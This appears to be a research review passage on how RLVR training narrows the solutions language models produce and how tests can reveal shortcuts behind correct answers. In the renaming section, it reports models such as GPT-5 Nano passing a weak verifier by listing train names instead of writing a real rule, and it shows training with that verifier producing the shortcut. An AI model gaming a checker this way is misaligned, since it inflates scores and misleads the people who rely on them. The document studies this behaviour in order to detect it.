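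In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent. When they removed the instruction too, no evaluation exceeded 23 percent. The successful run could not have taught the model mathematics, because it provided neither problems nor informative rewards. The instruction probably elicited a way of responding that the model already had, and random updates happened to strengthen it. The 68.5 percent figure also partly reflects selection, since identifying the best run requires knowing the correct answers.

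Mao and colleagues also trained two versions of OLMo 2 on identical rollouts with identical random rewards. The later version gained more on average, whichever version had written the rollouts. Rollout quality therefore can't be the only cause of the difference, contrary to what the explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation* would suggest. Mao and colleagues accept that the model may have learned to produce correct answers more reliably, without any deeper change.

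*Mirage or Method?* (2025) likewise found that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two types of task, although the model almost never wrote code. The finding that random rewards can raise scores has held up, as has the warning that the effect depends on the model, the task and luck. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause an open question, partly because the studies use different prompts, models and clipping settings.

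### Can a test reveal which problems a model trained on?

The completion test detects questions that a model learned by predicting their text. It is less suited to problems that appeared only in reinforcement learning, because RLVR never trains the model to reproduce the question or a reference solution. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen2-7B was trained with RLVR on only some MATH-500 problems. Accuracy on the other problems fell to 8.8 percent, while accuracy on the training problems ended at 17.0 percent. The gap grew from 0.9 to 8.2 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.8 to 15.9. Tests based on the probability of a known solution still had little to detect.

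Newer detectors therefore examine what the model writes. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) finds that a model's behaviour on a prompt is a better sign of whether it was trained on that prompt than how well it fits a fixed answer. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) looks for reasoning that has converged on a common structure, and tests this on released models whose training problems are public.

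Testing a detector requires a fair comparison between problems the model was trained on and problems it wasn't. Tao and colleagues added half of the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems to a training set of about 46,000 and held out the other half. The 2025 problems were too recent to be in the models' original training data, so a difference between the halves should come from reinforcement learning. Gwak and colleagues compared 30 problems from each model's reinforcement-learning data with 30 from the 2026 AIME. The older problems may also have appeared in the model's original training text, so a detector could separate the two groups without detecting reinforcement learning.

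## Which correct solutions disappear during training, and where in the trace?

Similar traces are a sign that a policy has narrowed, but they don't show which correct solutions it has stopped producing. Identifying those requires a way to tell every correct solution apart, which doesn't exist for most mathematics problems. Two studies from 2026 used tasks where a program can distinguish the correct solutions.

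### Counting every solution to a puzzle

Zhou and Li wrote a solver that lists every valid answer to a Countdown puzzle. It counts expressions as one solution if they differ only in the order or grouping of sums and products. A second solver, which shares no code with the first, produced the same lists for all 500 puzzles they checked. They sampled 320 responses per puzzle and measured *coverage*, the share of a puzzle's solutions that appear at least once, averaged over puzzles. If a puzzle has four solutions and all the correct responses give the same one, its coverage is 0.25.

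The analysis covered two training runs, one using PPO on Qwen2.5-3B and the other using GRPO on the instruction-following version of that model. The checkpoints for the GRPO run came from a public series. The test puzzles, 150 for the first run and 135 for the second, each had three or four numbers and did not appear in the training data.

| Run | Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@256 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
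| PPO | Starting model | 0.001 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
| PPO | Step 25 | 0.005 | 0.416 | 0.189 |
| PPO | Step 50 | 0.051 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| PPO | Step 150 | 0.323 | 0.457 | 0.152 |
| PPO | Step 275 | 0.285 | 0.385 | 0.111 |
| GRPO | Step 25 | 0.121 | 0.750 | 0.467 |
| GRPO | Step 450 | 0.429 | 0.621 | 0.268 |

In the PPO run, coverage first rose from 0.097 to 0.337 as the model learned the answer format, which fewer than 3 percent of the starting model's outputs followed. Coverage then fell by two thirds between steps 50 and 275, so the final model found only slightly more solutions than the starting model. Over the same steps, pass@1 rose from 0.051 to 0.285. The paper's text describes this rise as more than fiftyfold, but these figures give a factor of 5.6; measured from step 25, the factor is 57.

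At step 50, the model solved 91 of the 150 puzzles at least once in 320 attempts. At step 275, it solved 58 of those and no new ones. On these 58 puzzles, single-attempt accuracy rose from 12 to 74 percent, while coverage fell from 0.564 to 0.286. The model had therefore become much more reliable on them but used fewer solutions.

On the other 33 puzzles it now failed every time, even with 2,048 attempts per puzzle. The model lost whole problems here, not just alternative solutions, but the cause is unclear. None of the 320 responses to each of these puzzles contained an answer the program could read. Zhou and Li cut responses off at 256 tokens, although training had allowed 1,024, so the model may still have been searching when it reached the limit. Across all 150 puzzles, 29.0 percent of responses contained a readable answer and 28.5 percent were correct, so the model was nearly always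 right when it did answer. A tight token limit is unlikely to explain the losses in the GRPO run. That evaluation allowed 1,024 tokens, and about 94 percent of the late model's responses had the right format, but pass@256 still fell.

### Starting a solution and finishing it

A solution can disappear because the model no longer starts it or because it can no longer finish it. To separate these causes, Zhou and Li grouped solutions into families by their first number and operator. The two solutions from the original example, 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7, both belong to the family that opens with "4 ×". The probability of solving a puzzle through a family is

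(probability of opening that family) × (probability of finishing correctly after that opening).

They call the first factor *access* and the second *execution*. If a model starts a solution from a family in 1 percent of its responses and finishes half of those correctly, only 0.5 percent of its responses will be correct solutions from that family, and a few hundred samples may contain none.

To measure where correct solutions had lost probability, Zhou and Li fed solutions written by the solver to an early and a late checkpoint and recorded the probability each checkpoint assigned to every token. In the PPO run, the log-probability of tokens before the first operator fell by an average of 4.50 between steps 25 and 275, making a typical one about 90 times less likely. Later tokens fell by an average of only 0.28, or a factor of about 1.3. The average drop in log-probability per token was 16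 times larger before the first operator than after it in the PPO run, and 11 times larger in the GRPO run.

Those ratios overstate the contrast somewhat, because the opening is much shorter than the rest of the solution. In the PPO run, the total fall was 8.5 before the operator and 3.1 after it, so the opening accounted for about three quarters of the loss. Zhou and Li say the largest fall is at the number immediately before the operator, but in their token-by-token figures it is three tokens before. Part of the shift may therefore be in how the model leads into its first calculation, and not only in which number it picks.

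In a second test, the researchers supplied the opening, with text such as "Let me try: 4 *", and let the model continue. This raised the rate of correct solutions within the chosen family from 0.018 to 0.212 at step 275 of the PPO run, and from 0.104 to 0.188 in the GRPO run. Some increase is automatic, because without the supplied opening the model also has to pick that family.

Given the same kind of opening, the PPO model finished correctly 11.3 percent of the time at step 50 and 21.2 percent at step 275. Choosing continuations at random would succeed about 7.0 percent of the time. So the model became better at finishing solutions while it started fewer kinds of them. Twenty-eight families that were fairly common at step 50 were absent from all 320 samples at step 275. When given the openings of these families, the model finished correctly in 53 percent of attempts at step 275, against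 48 percent at step 50.

Some missing solutions were harder to recover. In a larger set of 276 families that the late model never opened, the success rate with a supplied opening was only 0.087. On a set of 82 four-number puzzles, it was 0.049, compared with an expected 0.013 for random continuation. Most of the average success must therefore come from three-number puzzles, where little work remains after the opening. In the GRPO run, supplying the opening reduced the overall rate of correct answers from 0.434 to 0.354, which suggests that the model had come to favour openings it could use well.

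### Attempts to recover the lost solutions

If the model can still finish solutions that it rarely starts, changing how it starts should recover some of them. Zhou and Li tried several changes on 100 puzzles, with 64 samples per puzzle. Averaging the weights from steps 50 and 275 in layers 20 to 28 raised coverage by 37 percent, from 0.111 to 0.152. Pass@1 rose from 0.278 to 0.305, a difference small enough to be chance. Drawing half the samples from each checkpoint raised coverage more, to 0.211, but reduced pass@1 to 0.161. Asking the late model for a different method raised coverage only to 0.125.

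The averaged weights affect every token, so the layer result alone doesn't prove that openings were the problem. In a more direct test, the researchers divided the model's attempts among all openings that could lead to a solution and compared the results with ordinary sampling under the same token budget. Coverage was 0.077 higher late in training, at step 275, but no higher at step 50, before the policy had narrowed. The method relies on the solver to identify useful openings, so it tests the explanation but isn't a practical remedy.

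Accuracy can also improve without such a large loss of coverage. Zhou and Li fine-tuned a model on four solver-written solutions per puzzle, and it reached a coverage of 0.709 with a pass@1 of 0.333. The late GRPO model had a coverage of 0.268 and a pass@1 of 0.429. But the fine-tuned model learned from varied solutions that reinforcement learning would have had to discover. When they then trained that model with GRPO, its output entropy dropped to a low level, a sign that probability was concentrating again.

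No solver can list every solution to an ordinary mathematics problem, so Zhou and Li measured the entropy of the first calculation instead. After RLVR, Qwen2.5-7B's average pass@1 over six benchmarks rose from 0.379 to 0.510, while the entropy of its first calculation fell from 1.063 to 0.744. Its pass@64 hardly changed. In one problem, the model must work out how many cookies a man baked last year from the number left after several changes. The starting model worked backwards from the final number in 10 of 64 responses, but the trained model never did, and in 53 responses it set up an equation instead.

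This is weaker evidence than the Countdown results because two traces can start with different calculations and then follow the same method, or start the same way and diverge later. The effect also depends on earlier training. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, an open model already fine-tuned in two other stages, RLVR raised pass@1 from 0.508 to 0.613 while the entropy fell only from 1.269 to 1.137.

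### A measure that separates diversity from accuracy

The second study, *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026), covers more kinds of task. It introduced ModeBench, a benchmark whose verifier returns both whether an answer is correct and which solution mode it belongs to. ModeBench has five kinds of problem: Countdown, colouring a graph so that connected points differ, writing a small Python function, choosing steps to solve an equation, and selecting ingredients that meet nutritional limits.

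Counting the different correct answers in a batch of samples would be a poor measure of diversity, because a more accurate model gets more chances to show variety. d'Aliberti and colleagues instead use

diversity = 1 − Σ q²,

where q is each mode's share of the correct answers. This is the probability that two correct answers, drawn at random, belong to different modes. It is 0 if every correct answer is the same and 0.5 if two modes are equally common.

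Counting the distinct correct solutions in a fixed number of attempts can make a model look more varied when its successes have become less varied, because the count also rises with the success rate. Suppose a model solves a puzzle in 20 percent of attempts and splits its successes equally between two solutions. The diversity of its successes is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5, and eight attempts contain an average of 1.14 distinct solutions. After training, it succeeds in 90 percent of attempts, but nine tenths of its successes use the first solution. Diversity falls to 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18, while the average number of distinct solutions in eight attempts rises to 1.53.

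d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on each kind of problem with GRPO and two related algorithms, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL, which compute the advantage differently. Diversity on new problems fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. The starkest drop was on the Python task, where the starting model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, that number fell to as low as 22.

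The measure is defined only for problems with at least two correct responses. Training changes which problems qualify, so the averages before and after training may cover different sets of problems. This could account for some of the change in diversity, although such a bias seems unlikely to produce nearly the same result across five tasks and three algorithms. The paper attributes the decline to the rich-get-richer effect described earlier and proposes countering it by training on one stored example of each discovered mode.

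They also tested seven hosted models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On the first three difficulty levels, these models answered 99.1 percent of the problems correctly, but their average diversity was only 0.232. The most diverse model with fewer than 2 billion parameters had a diversity of 0.570 but was right only 27.3 percent of the time. On the graph problems of the third level, all 1,024 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol were correct, but eight attempts at a problem produced an average of 1.16 different colourings.

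These results show that highly accurate models can be very repetitive, but not that RLVR caused the repetition, because the models weren't compared with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Models also give only their final answers in ModeBench. A model could reason in several ways and still reach the same colouring, so low diversity in its answers doesn't imply low diversity in its reasoning.

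### A small number of decisive tokens

In Countdown, the changes were concentrated in the openings of traces, which fits a broader finding about RLVR. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by RLVR, one with DAPO and one with SimpleRL. At each position in traces from the trained models, the study compared the trained model's next-token probabilities with those of the starting model. The probabilities were almost identical at more than 83 percent of positions for DAPO and more than 98 percent for SimpleRL. Differences were largest on average near the start of a response and rose slightly again near the end.

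Even where the two models' probabilities differed substantially, the trained model's top-ranked option was among the starting model's top three more than 80 percent of the time for DAPO and more than 90 percent for SimpleRL. Training mostly reordered options that the starting model already ranked highly.

To test whether these changes mattered, Meng and colleagues let the starting model write a response but used the trained model's token wherever the two models differed by more than a set amount. With SimpleRL, changing about 38 tokens per response raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 8 percent to more than 25 percent, roughly the trained model's level. In the reverse experiment, they put about 29 of the starting model's tokens into each of the trained model's responses, and accuracy fell back to about 8 percent. The DAPO model had improved more, and it took about 280 tokens to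 reproduce its gain and 173 to erase it.

Most of the improvement therefore depends on a small share of the tokens. The starting model may still have been far from producing the same traces. If it gave each of 38 necessary choices a probability of one half, it would make all of them correctly about 4 times in a trillion. This is only an illustration, since the real choices need not all be necessary, but many small, familiar changes can add up to an unfamiliar trace. The starting model also couldn't have made the substitutions alone, because the trained model determined where they occurred and what they were.

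The experiment measured accuracy and did not identify which solutions were lost. Its results support one part of Zhou and Li's account, that early choices change most, but there were also large differences later in some responses. Longer mathematical solutions also contain many more decisions than a Countdown puzzle.

### Problems learned and forgotten

Training can also change which problems a model solves. *RLoop* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO and compared pairs of checkpoints from the same run, counting the validation problems that only the later checkpoint could solve and those that only the earlier one could. The model kept learning to solve new problems throughout training, but it also lost the ability to solve some old ones. The share lost was often more than 10 percent and reached 35 percent between some distant checkpoints.

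In the same run, the reward on training problems rose for more than 700 steps, but accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems stopped improving after about 140. Zeng and colleagues attribute this plateau to the model forgetting as fast as it learned. Traces from checkpoints further apart in training were also less alike, so the policy was moving to different ways of writing solutions as well as repeating old ones.

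Some of the apparent forgetting could be chance. The rates come from 32 sampled responses per problem at each checkpoint. Suppose a problem counts as solved if any of the 32 is correct, and the model has a 2 percent chance of success on each attempt. There would be about a 25 percent chance that the first checkpoint solves the problem and the second does not, even if training had changed nothing. The high rates between distant checkpoints probably include real losses, but the rates do not directly measure how much ability the model has forgotten.

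This objection applies less to their final results, which compare total scores. One reinforcement learning run raised single-attempt accuracy on all four test sets. Pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, rose from 46.7 to 63.3 percent on the AIME problems but fell on the other three sets, for example from 76.0 to 70.2 percent on the MATH problems.

### What does narrowing say about a procedure?

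A model can lose alternative solutions and still generalise. The PPO model became more accurate on the 58 Countdown puzzles that it solved both early and late in training, despite having fewer ways to solve them. These puzzles were not in its training set, so it could not have improved by repeating stored answers and must have become better at solving new puzzles of the same kind.

The Python task can also be solved by a fixed-order search, like the Countdown search described earlier. In one ModeBench problem, a function must return a divisor, other than 1 and the number itself, for each of 18, 82, 91 and 93. There are 32 valid combinations of answers. A function that tries 2, 3, 5 and 7 in order and returns the first divisor it finds will always give 2, 2, 7 and 3. Its diversity is zero, but it works for every composite number below 121 and would solve all the first-level problems, whose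 numbers go up to 96. The number of problems solved in several ways fell from 73 to 22. The model may have settled on a rule like this, or it may have come to repeat a few functions written for particular numbers, and the diversity score is the same in both cases.

Narrowing becomes a failure to generalise if the remaining solutions don't work on a new problem. At comparable points just before an operator, the late model in Zhou and Li's PPO run chose addition about 82 percent of the time and multiplication only 0.1 percent of the time. Reaching 42 from 2, 3 and 7 requires multiplying all three numbers. A model that always starts by adding would fail this puzzle however reliably it solved others, but one that tried addition first and then other operators would solve it, even if its answers to most puzzles were just as repetitive. Telling the two models apart requires a puzzle that can't be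 solved by starting with addition.

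## Which tests reveal a shortcut behind correct answers?

One way to test for a shortcut is to change something that a sound method can handle but the suspected shortcut can't. A Countdown puzzle that can't be solved by starting with addition is one example. Sticky actions did the same for game-playing agents by disturbing their moves. For language models, researchers have changed the rules, checked the solution as well as the answer, renamed the objects in a problem, and made problems harder while tracking which strategy the model used. All four tests have exposed failures that ordinary accuracy scores missed, but each can also suggest a shortcut where there is none.

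### Changing the rules

In the card game described earlier, Chu and colleagues changed the values of the jack, queen and king after training, from 10 each to 11, 12 and 13. They also tested a model on following written directions through city streets. The model moved by compass direction during training, such as north or southwest, but in the test it had to choose between left, right, slightly left and slightly right. The prompt always stated the current rule.

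Each task had a text version and a version with images. Chu and colleagues first gave the model, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, some supervised fine-tuning. They then continued with either reinforcement learning or more supervised fine-tuning, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows the success rate under the new rule, in percent.

| Task | Shared starting point | After reinforcement learning | After more supervised fine-tuning |
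|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

The navigation figures measure accuracy on single steps, so they are higher than the success rates for whole routes would be. If mistakes were independent, a model with 91.8 percent accuracy per step would complete a little over 40 percent of ten-step routes.

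Reinforcement learning raised all four scores, while further supervised fine-tuning lowered them all. The two methods also had opposite effects when the task's appearance changed. Training on images of black cards with reinforcement learning raised success on red cards from 23.6 to 41.2 percent, while supervised fine-tuning on black cards lowered it to 13.7 percent.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning taught more than a response to one fixed rule. But the gain on cards depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from the verifier. Success under the new rule rose by 5.99 percentage points with ten verification steps, but by only 0.48 with one, which is closer to ordinary RLVR. The result also depended on how much supervised fine-tuning came first. Without any, the model's responses rambled, the verifier had nothing usable to score, and no run improved. After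 too much, reinforcement learning could not restore performance under the new rule.

### Did the model lack the skill or ignore the rule?

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* gives evidence that the low scores after supervised fine-tuning come from ignoring the new rule, not from losing the ability to do the arithmetic. It reproduced the card experiment and added a *fake environment*, in which the prompt states a new rule but the program still scores by the old one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on bare answers with face cards worth 10, solved none of the puzzles in which they were worth 5. In the fake environment, where the prompt said 5 but the program still counted them as 10, the model solved 68 percent, close to its 71 percent on the original game.

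Varying the value of the face cards during fine-tuning mostly fixed this. Success with face cards worth 5 rose to 64 percent, and success in the fake environment fell to zero. But the same model solved only 6 percent of puzzles when the face cards were worth 11, 12 and 13. Those numbers never come up in a game where face cards count as 10. Chu and colleagues' test therefore changes both the rule and the range of numbers, and a model can fail it for either reason.

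Fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, again with varied rules, raised success with 11, 12 and 13 to 89 percent, against 76 percent for reinforcement learning. With five cards instead of four, reinforcement learning did better, at 37 percent against 23 percent. The written-out reasoning came from a model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning on the same game, so these results don't show that imitation can replace reinforcement learning. The study also chose its best checkpoints by their average score on the tests themselves.

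The 76 percent for reinforcement learning is far above the 15 percent that Chu and colleagues found after the same change of rule. The two studies used different models and training methods, and written-out reasoning is one likely cause of the gap. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues trained without long reasoning traces, and that many comparisons of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning measure whether a model keeps old abilities, not whether it gains new ones. In the text navigation task, for example, the model already got 80.8 percent of steps right under the new rule before the two kinds of training diverged.

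*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) tracked performance throughout supervised fine-tuning and found that an early checkpoint did best on changed tasks. The model lost some of that ability with further fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning recovered part of what was lost. If a comparison starts at the end of supervised fine-tuning, recovered ability can therefore look like new learning.

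Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, asked whether reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning had received comparable data. They trained models on mathematics and tested them on twelve other reasoning tasks. Supervised fine-tuning on one correct trace per problem generalised worse than reinforcement learning, which had used eight rollouts per problem. The gap closed when they matched the total number of traces, including those with wrong answers. Supervised fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning when trained on a mixture of traces from two models, but 90 percent of those traces came from a model already trained by reinforcement learning.

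Their results also include a probable false alarm. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the starting model scored 9.2 percent and the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 45.7 percent. A model fine-tuned on a stronger model's traces scored 1.1 percent, far below the roughly 10 percent expected from blind guessing, probably because the scoring program couldn't find most of its answers. Part of any gap on such a test may therefore reflect answer format rather than reasoning.

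### Checking the solution as well as the answer

A tester can also keep the problem unchanged and check more of the response. CoT-pass@k uses another model as the judge, but for some tasks a program can check the full solution. Alam and Rastogi chose scheduling and the longest increasing subsequence for this reason, and gave every instance exactly one best solution. They first rewarded Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only for the numerical answer, either the number of activities in the best schedule or the length of the subsequence. They then sampled 256 responses to each test problem and looked at the most common answer and the most common solution.

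In scheduling, the most common numerical answer was right on about 24 percent of problems before training and 68 percent afterwards, while the most common schedule was right on 0.4 percent before and 34 percent afterwards. Training improved the schedules even though the reward depended only on the answers. However, on at least half of the problems where the most common answer was right after training, the most common schedule was still wrong.

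For the longest increasing subsequence, where only the lengths had improved, the subsequence the model gave most often was correct for about 8 percent of lists. When Alam and Rastogi rewarded the exact subsequence instead, that figure rose to 42 percent. The model could therefore learn to produce many more correct subsequences, but rewarding the length had not led it to do so. In scheduling, rewarding the exact schedule raised the corresponding figure from 34 to 72 percent.

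A wrong subsequence doesn't prove that the length came from a shortcut. The reward depended only on the answer, so the model might have found the length by a reasonable method without learning to write out the subsequence accurately. This is probably not the full explanation, because the schedules improved even though the same kind of reward didn't score them.

### Was the sorting real?

The usual scheduling rule first sorts the activities by finishing time, and the models often started with a list that they presented as sorted. The full list was correctly sorted in 0.17 percent of cases for the starting model and 0.43 percent after training on answers. After training on exact schedules, the list was still correct only about 2 percent of the time, although the schedule the model produced most often was now right on 72 percent of problems. Alam and Rastogi conclude that the sorting step does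 not reliably produce the schedule. They also compare the 2 percent with a pass@256 of about 0.60 for exact schedules, but the 0.60 and the 72 percent can't both be right. If the most common schedule is right, at least one of the 256 samples is right, so pass@256 should be at least 0.72.

The conclusion is plausible, but the 2 percent figure probably understates how well the model sorted. The program searched for a paragraph that mentioned sorting, cut it off at words such as "so" or "select", and required every activity to appear exactly once. If it found no such list, it counted the sorting as wrong. Some errors in the order are also harmless. If the model swaps the activities that finish at 07:24 and 08:23 in the earlier five-activity example, the rule takes the one that finishes at 08:23, rejects the other because the two overlap, and ends with the same schedule. A more lenient measure,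 the longest stretch of the list in the right order, rose from 25 percent of the list for the starting model to 52 percent after training on exact schedules.

Rewarding the sorted list directly taught the model to give the complete list as its final answer, without removing overlapping activities, and scheduling accuracy fell to almost zero. Adding rewards for the right answer and schedule restored accuracy but did not improve the sorting.

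Alam and Rastogi also tried rewarding sorting first and then switching to rewarding the answer. The model recovered if the switch came after 10 updates, but after 30 it could not improve even on its training problems. By then nearly every rollout probably gave the sorted list and earned zero, which left GRPO nothing to reinforce.

### When a predictable answer is not a shortcut

Alam and Rastogi also looked for the rule behind the model's answers on the subsequence task. They described each list with simple features, such as its range and its longest run of rising numbers. They then used these features to train a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the length the language model would give, whether right or wrong. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average.

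R² was −0.002 for the starting model and 0.741 after training on answers alone, which Alam and Rastogi take to suggest that training amplified simple heuristics. A high R² shows that the model's answers vary with the list in a regular way. But the answers of a model that always gave the right length would also be predictable here, because the features contain enough information about that length.

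Some of the features come from patience sorting, a standard way to solve the problem. It reads the list from left to right and, for each length, keeps the smallest number that can end an increasing subsequence of that length. For the earlier example (797, 476, 335, 452, 606), it finishes with three numbers, 335, 452 and 606, because the longest increasing subsequence has length 3.

Alam and Rastogi left out the count itself but included the mean of these numbers, their standard deviation s, and their slope b, the average rise from one to the next on a fitted line. If L numbers are evenly spaced,

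L = √(1 + 12s²/b²).

In the example, s is 111.0 and b is 135.5, so the formula gives 3.01. Real lists are less regular, but the features still allow a close estimate of the right length. The features also include the lengths found by restricted searches that keep only two or three candidate subsequences, and those lengths should often be right on lists of 5 to 16 numbers.

The models' results fit this objection. The model trained on exact subsequences had an R² of 0.781, and the one given partial credit for getting the beginning right had an R² of 0.841. Their answers were more predictable than those of the model trained on lengths alone, although they gave the correct subsequence far more often. A better test would use lists on which a simple heuristic and the correct method give different lengths, to show which one the model follows.

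### Renaming the objects

In the train-sorting task, the shortcut appears in the answer itself, which makes it easier to identify. Helff and colleagues give an example with two trains. Train0 is eastbound and has a red car, and train1 is westbound and has a blue one. Written as a short logic program, the intended rule is

`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).`

This means that train T is eastbound if it has a car C and the colour of C is red. The shortcut is simply

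`eastbound(train0).`

The ordinary verifier accepts both the rule and the list. The renaming test changes train0 to t1 and train1 to t2 and renames their cars in the same way, but leaves the colours alone. The rule still works, but the list fails because it refers to train0, which no longer exists.

One of the less obvious shortcuts came from GPT-5, which wrote what looked like a rule about cars but was a long series of alternatives, each naming one particular car. A reader skimming it might miss this, but the renaming test detects it.

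Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 tasks across 20 levels of difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, took the shortcut 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 times at medium and 84 times at high (83 in their breakdown by difficulty). Most of the shortcuts came on the hardest tasks. Greater effort also helped the model find more real rules, about 795 at high effort compared with about 550 at low, or roughly three more for every added shortcut.

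Shortcuts can still raise measured accuracy by a large amount. In the hardest quarter of the tasks, GPT-5-mini at high effort wrote a valid rule 44 percent of the time, but the ordinary verifier would have accepted about 68 percent of its answers. GPT-5 Nano, an even smaller model, wrote a valid rule on 3 percent of those tasks and took the shortcut on 184 of the 250, so the ordinary verifier would have accepted about 77 percent of its answers.

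### Does RLVR cause the shortcut?

Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in any model that they classed as trained without RLVR, including GPT-4o and Mistral's Ministral models. They conclude that the behaviour is specific to RLVR-trained models, but their comparison doesn't fully support this. OpenAI has not published full details of how it trained its models, so the researchers had to presume which ones used RLVR. The two groups of models also differ in size, ability and amount of reasoning, and about half of the Ministral models' answers weren't valid programs.

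RLVR didn't always lead to shortcuts. Two versions of OLMo 3, whose use of RLVR is public, took none. OLMo 3.1, which was trained with RLVR for longer, took 13. GPT-5 took only 4, while GPT-5 Nano took 368, nearly three quarters of the shortcuts in the study.

Helff and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model for about 500 steps, changing only whether the reward came from the ordinary verifier or the renaming verifier. The copy trained with the ordinary verifier improved on both verifiers together until about step 250. After that, its ordinary score kept rising while its renaming score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. For the copy trained with the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

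The experiment shows that a weak verifier can cause the shortcut in this model and that a stricter one can prevent it. It covers one model and one kind of task, so it can't show how often the same thing happens in mathematics or programming.

A model can also pass the renaming test without finding a general rule. It could write one condition for each eastbound train using that train's features, such as "has a red car with two wheels, or has a long blue car, or carries three barrels". This rule would still work after any change of names but would fail on new trains. Detecting the shortcut therefore requires testing the rule on trains that the model didn't see when it wrote it.

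The test can give a false positive when a task legitimately depends on names. If the task is to identify the eastbound trains, a list of names is the right answer. Here the task was to give a rule based on the trains' features, so a list was clearly a failure.

### Making problems harder and watching the strategy

Renaming can reveal a shortcut when the shortcut leaves particular names in the answer. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) studied a failure that occurred without any shortcut in training. They gave a model the code of a function and one of its outputs, and asked for several inputs that would produce that output.

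One of Pang and Wang's functions takes a string of digits and returns the absolute difference between each digit and the next, wrapping around from the last digit to the first. Given the output 22, the model can work out that the input has two digits that differ by 2, and answer 20, 31 and 42. Pang and Wang call this *derivation*. They call it *enumeration* when the model instead guesses complete inputs and checks them one at a time.

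Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on 18 functions and tested on 6 others. The easiest test kept the training conditions, with outputs of four to six digits and two inputs to find. Of the four harder tests, one had more inputs to find, one had longer outputs, and one had both. The fourth, Length Change, used functions whose inputs and outputs differ in length, whereas the two lengths had always been equal in training.

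On the easiest test, which used new functions, the model used derivation in 85 percent of its traces and was about 90 percent accurate. By the standard used earlier, it had learned a procedure that worked on some unseen problems. Accuracy stayed above 80 percent on the harder test that required only more inputs. On each of the other three harder tests, derivation fell below 50 percent of traces, and on one of them, Length Change, accuracy fell to 6 percent. Most failures were long loops in which the model kept trying inputs until it ran out of tokens.

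On harder problems, the model often failed to use a method that it used reliably on easier ones, so it was not simply unable to derive inputs. Pang and Wang argue that this is not reward hacking, since the model had earned its training reward with the intended method.

### One-solution problems

Pang and Wang then trained another copy of the model on an equal mix of the original functions and *bijective* ones, for which each output has exactly one possible input. One such function reverses the digits and adds 1 to each. They repeated the comparison three times. On Length Change, the mix raised average accuracy from 5.3 to 21.7 percent and the share of traces using derivation from 48 to 93 percent.

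The advantage of the one-solution functions is probably that guessing hardly ever works on them. With five digits and one right input, a random guess has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right. When several inputs are right, guessing earns more reward, so training does less to favour deriving the answer. Resemblance to the test and greater difficulty are less likely explanations, because the test asks for several inputs and the one-solution functions are not clearly harder.

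Cutting the maximum response length from about 8,000 tokens to 5,000 also made guessing less useful and increased the use of derivation, as did adding restrictions on the digits. Adding more functions of the original kind did not have the same benefit, so a greater variety of functions is unlikely to explain the improvement.

Deriving answers more often can't explain the full gain in accuracy. If every success on Length Change came from derivation, the original model's derivations succeeded about 11 percent of the time and the co-trained model's about 23 percent. At an 11 percent success rate, raising the share of derivation to 93 percent would have produced an accuracy of only about 10 percent. The co-trained model must also have become better at carrying out the method or applied it to more suitable problems.

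Even then, it failed most of the time. Training on three one-solution functions for every original function led to the most derivation but lower accuracy than the equal mix. In a sample of problems where the models disagreed, the model trained on the three-to-one mix made more mistakes in execution and sometimes gave fewer inputs than the question asked for. A model can choose a sound method and still lack the arithmetic or practice to finish it. Supplying the first steps of a derivation, as Zhou and Li supplied openings in Countdown, would help show whether a model fails at choosing a method or at completing it.

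### How far can we trust the strategy labels?

The derivation figures come from another language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, which read each trace and labelled it. Its labels matched Pang and Wang's on 96 of 100 randomly chosen traces. Random errors at that rate couldn't explain the difference between 48 and 93 percent.

How the labels are defined is a bigger concern. The judge could label a trace as a loop, and the published figures count loops as enumeration. Under the judge's instructions, a trace that began with valid derivation still counted as a loop if the model spent most of its tokens repeating itself. So if a harder problem makes a model get stuck this way halfway through a derivation, the trace counts as enumeration. Some of the apparent change in strategy may therefore be a failure to finish, and agreement with human labels wouldn't reveal this if the people used the same definitions.

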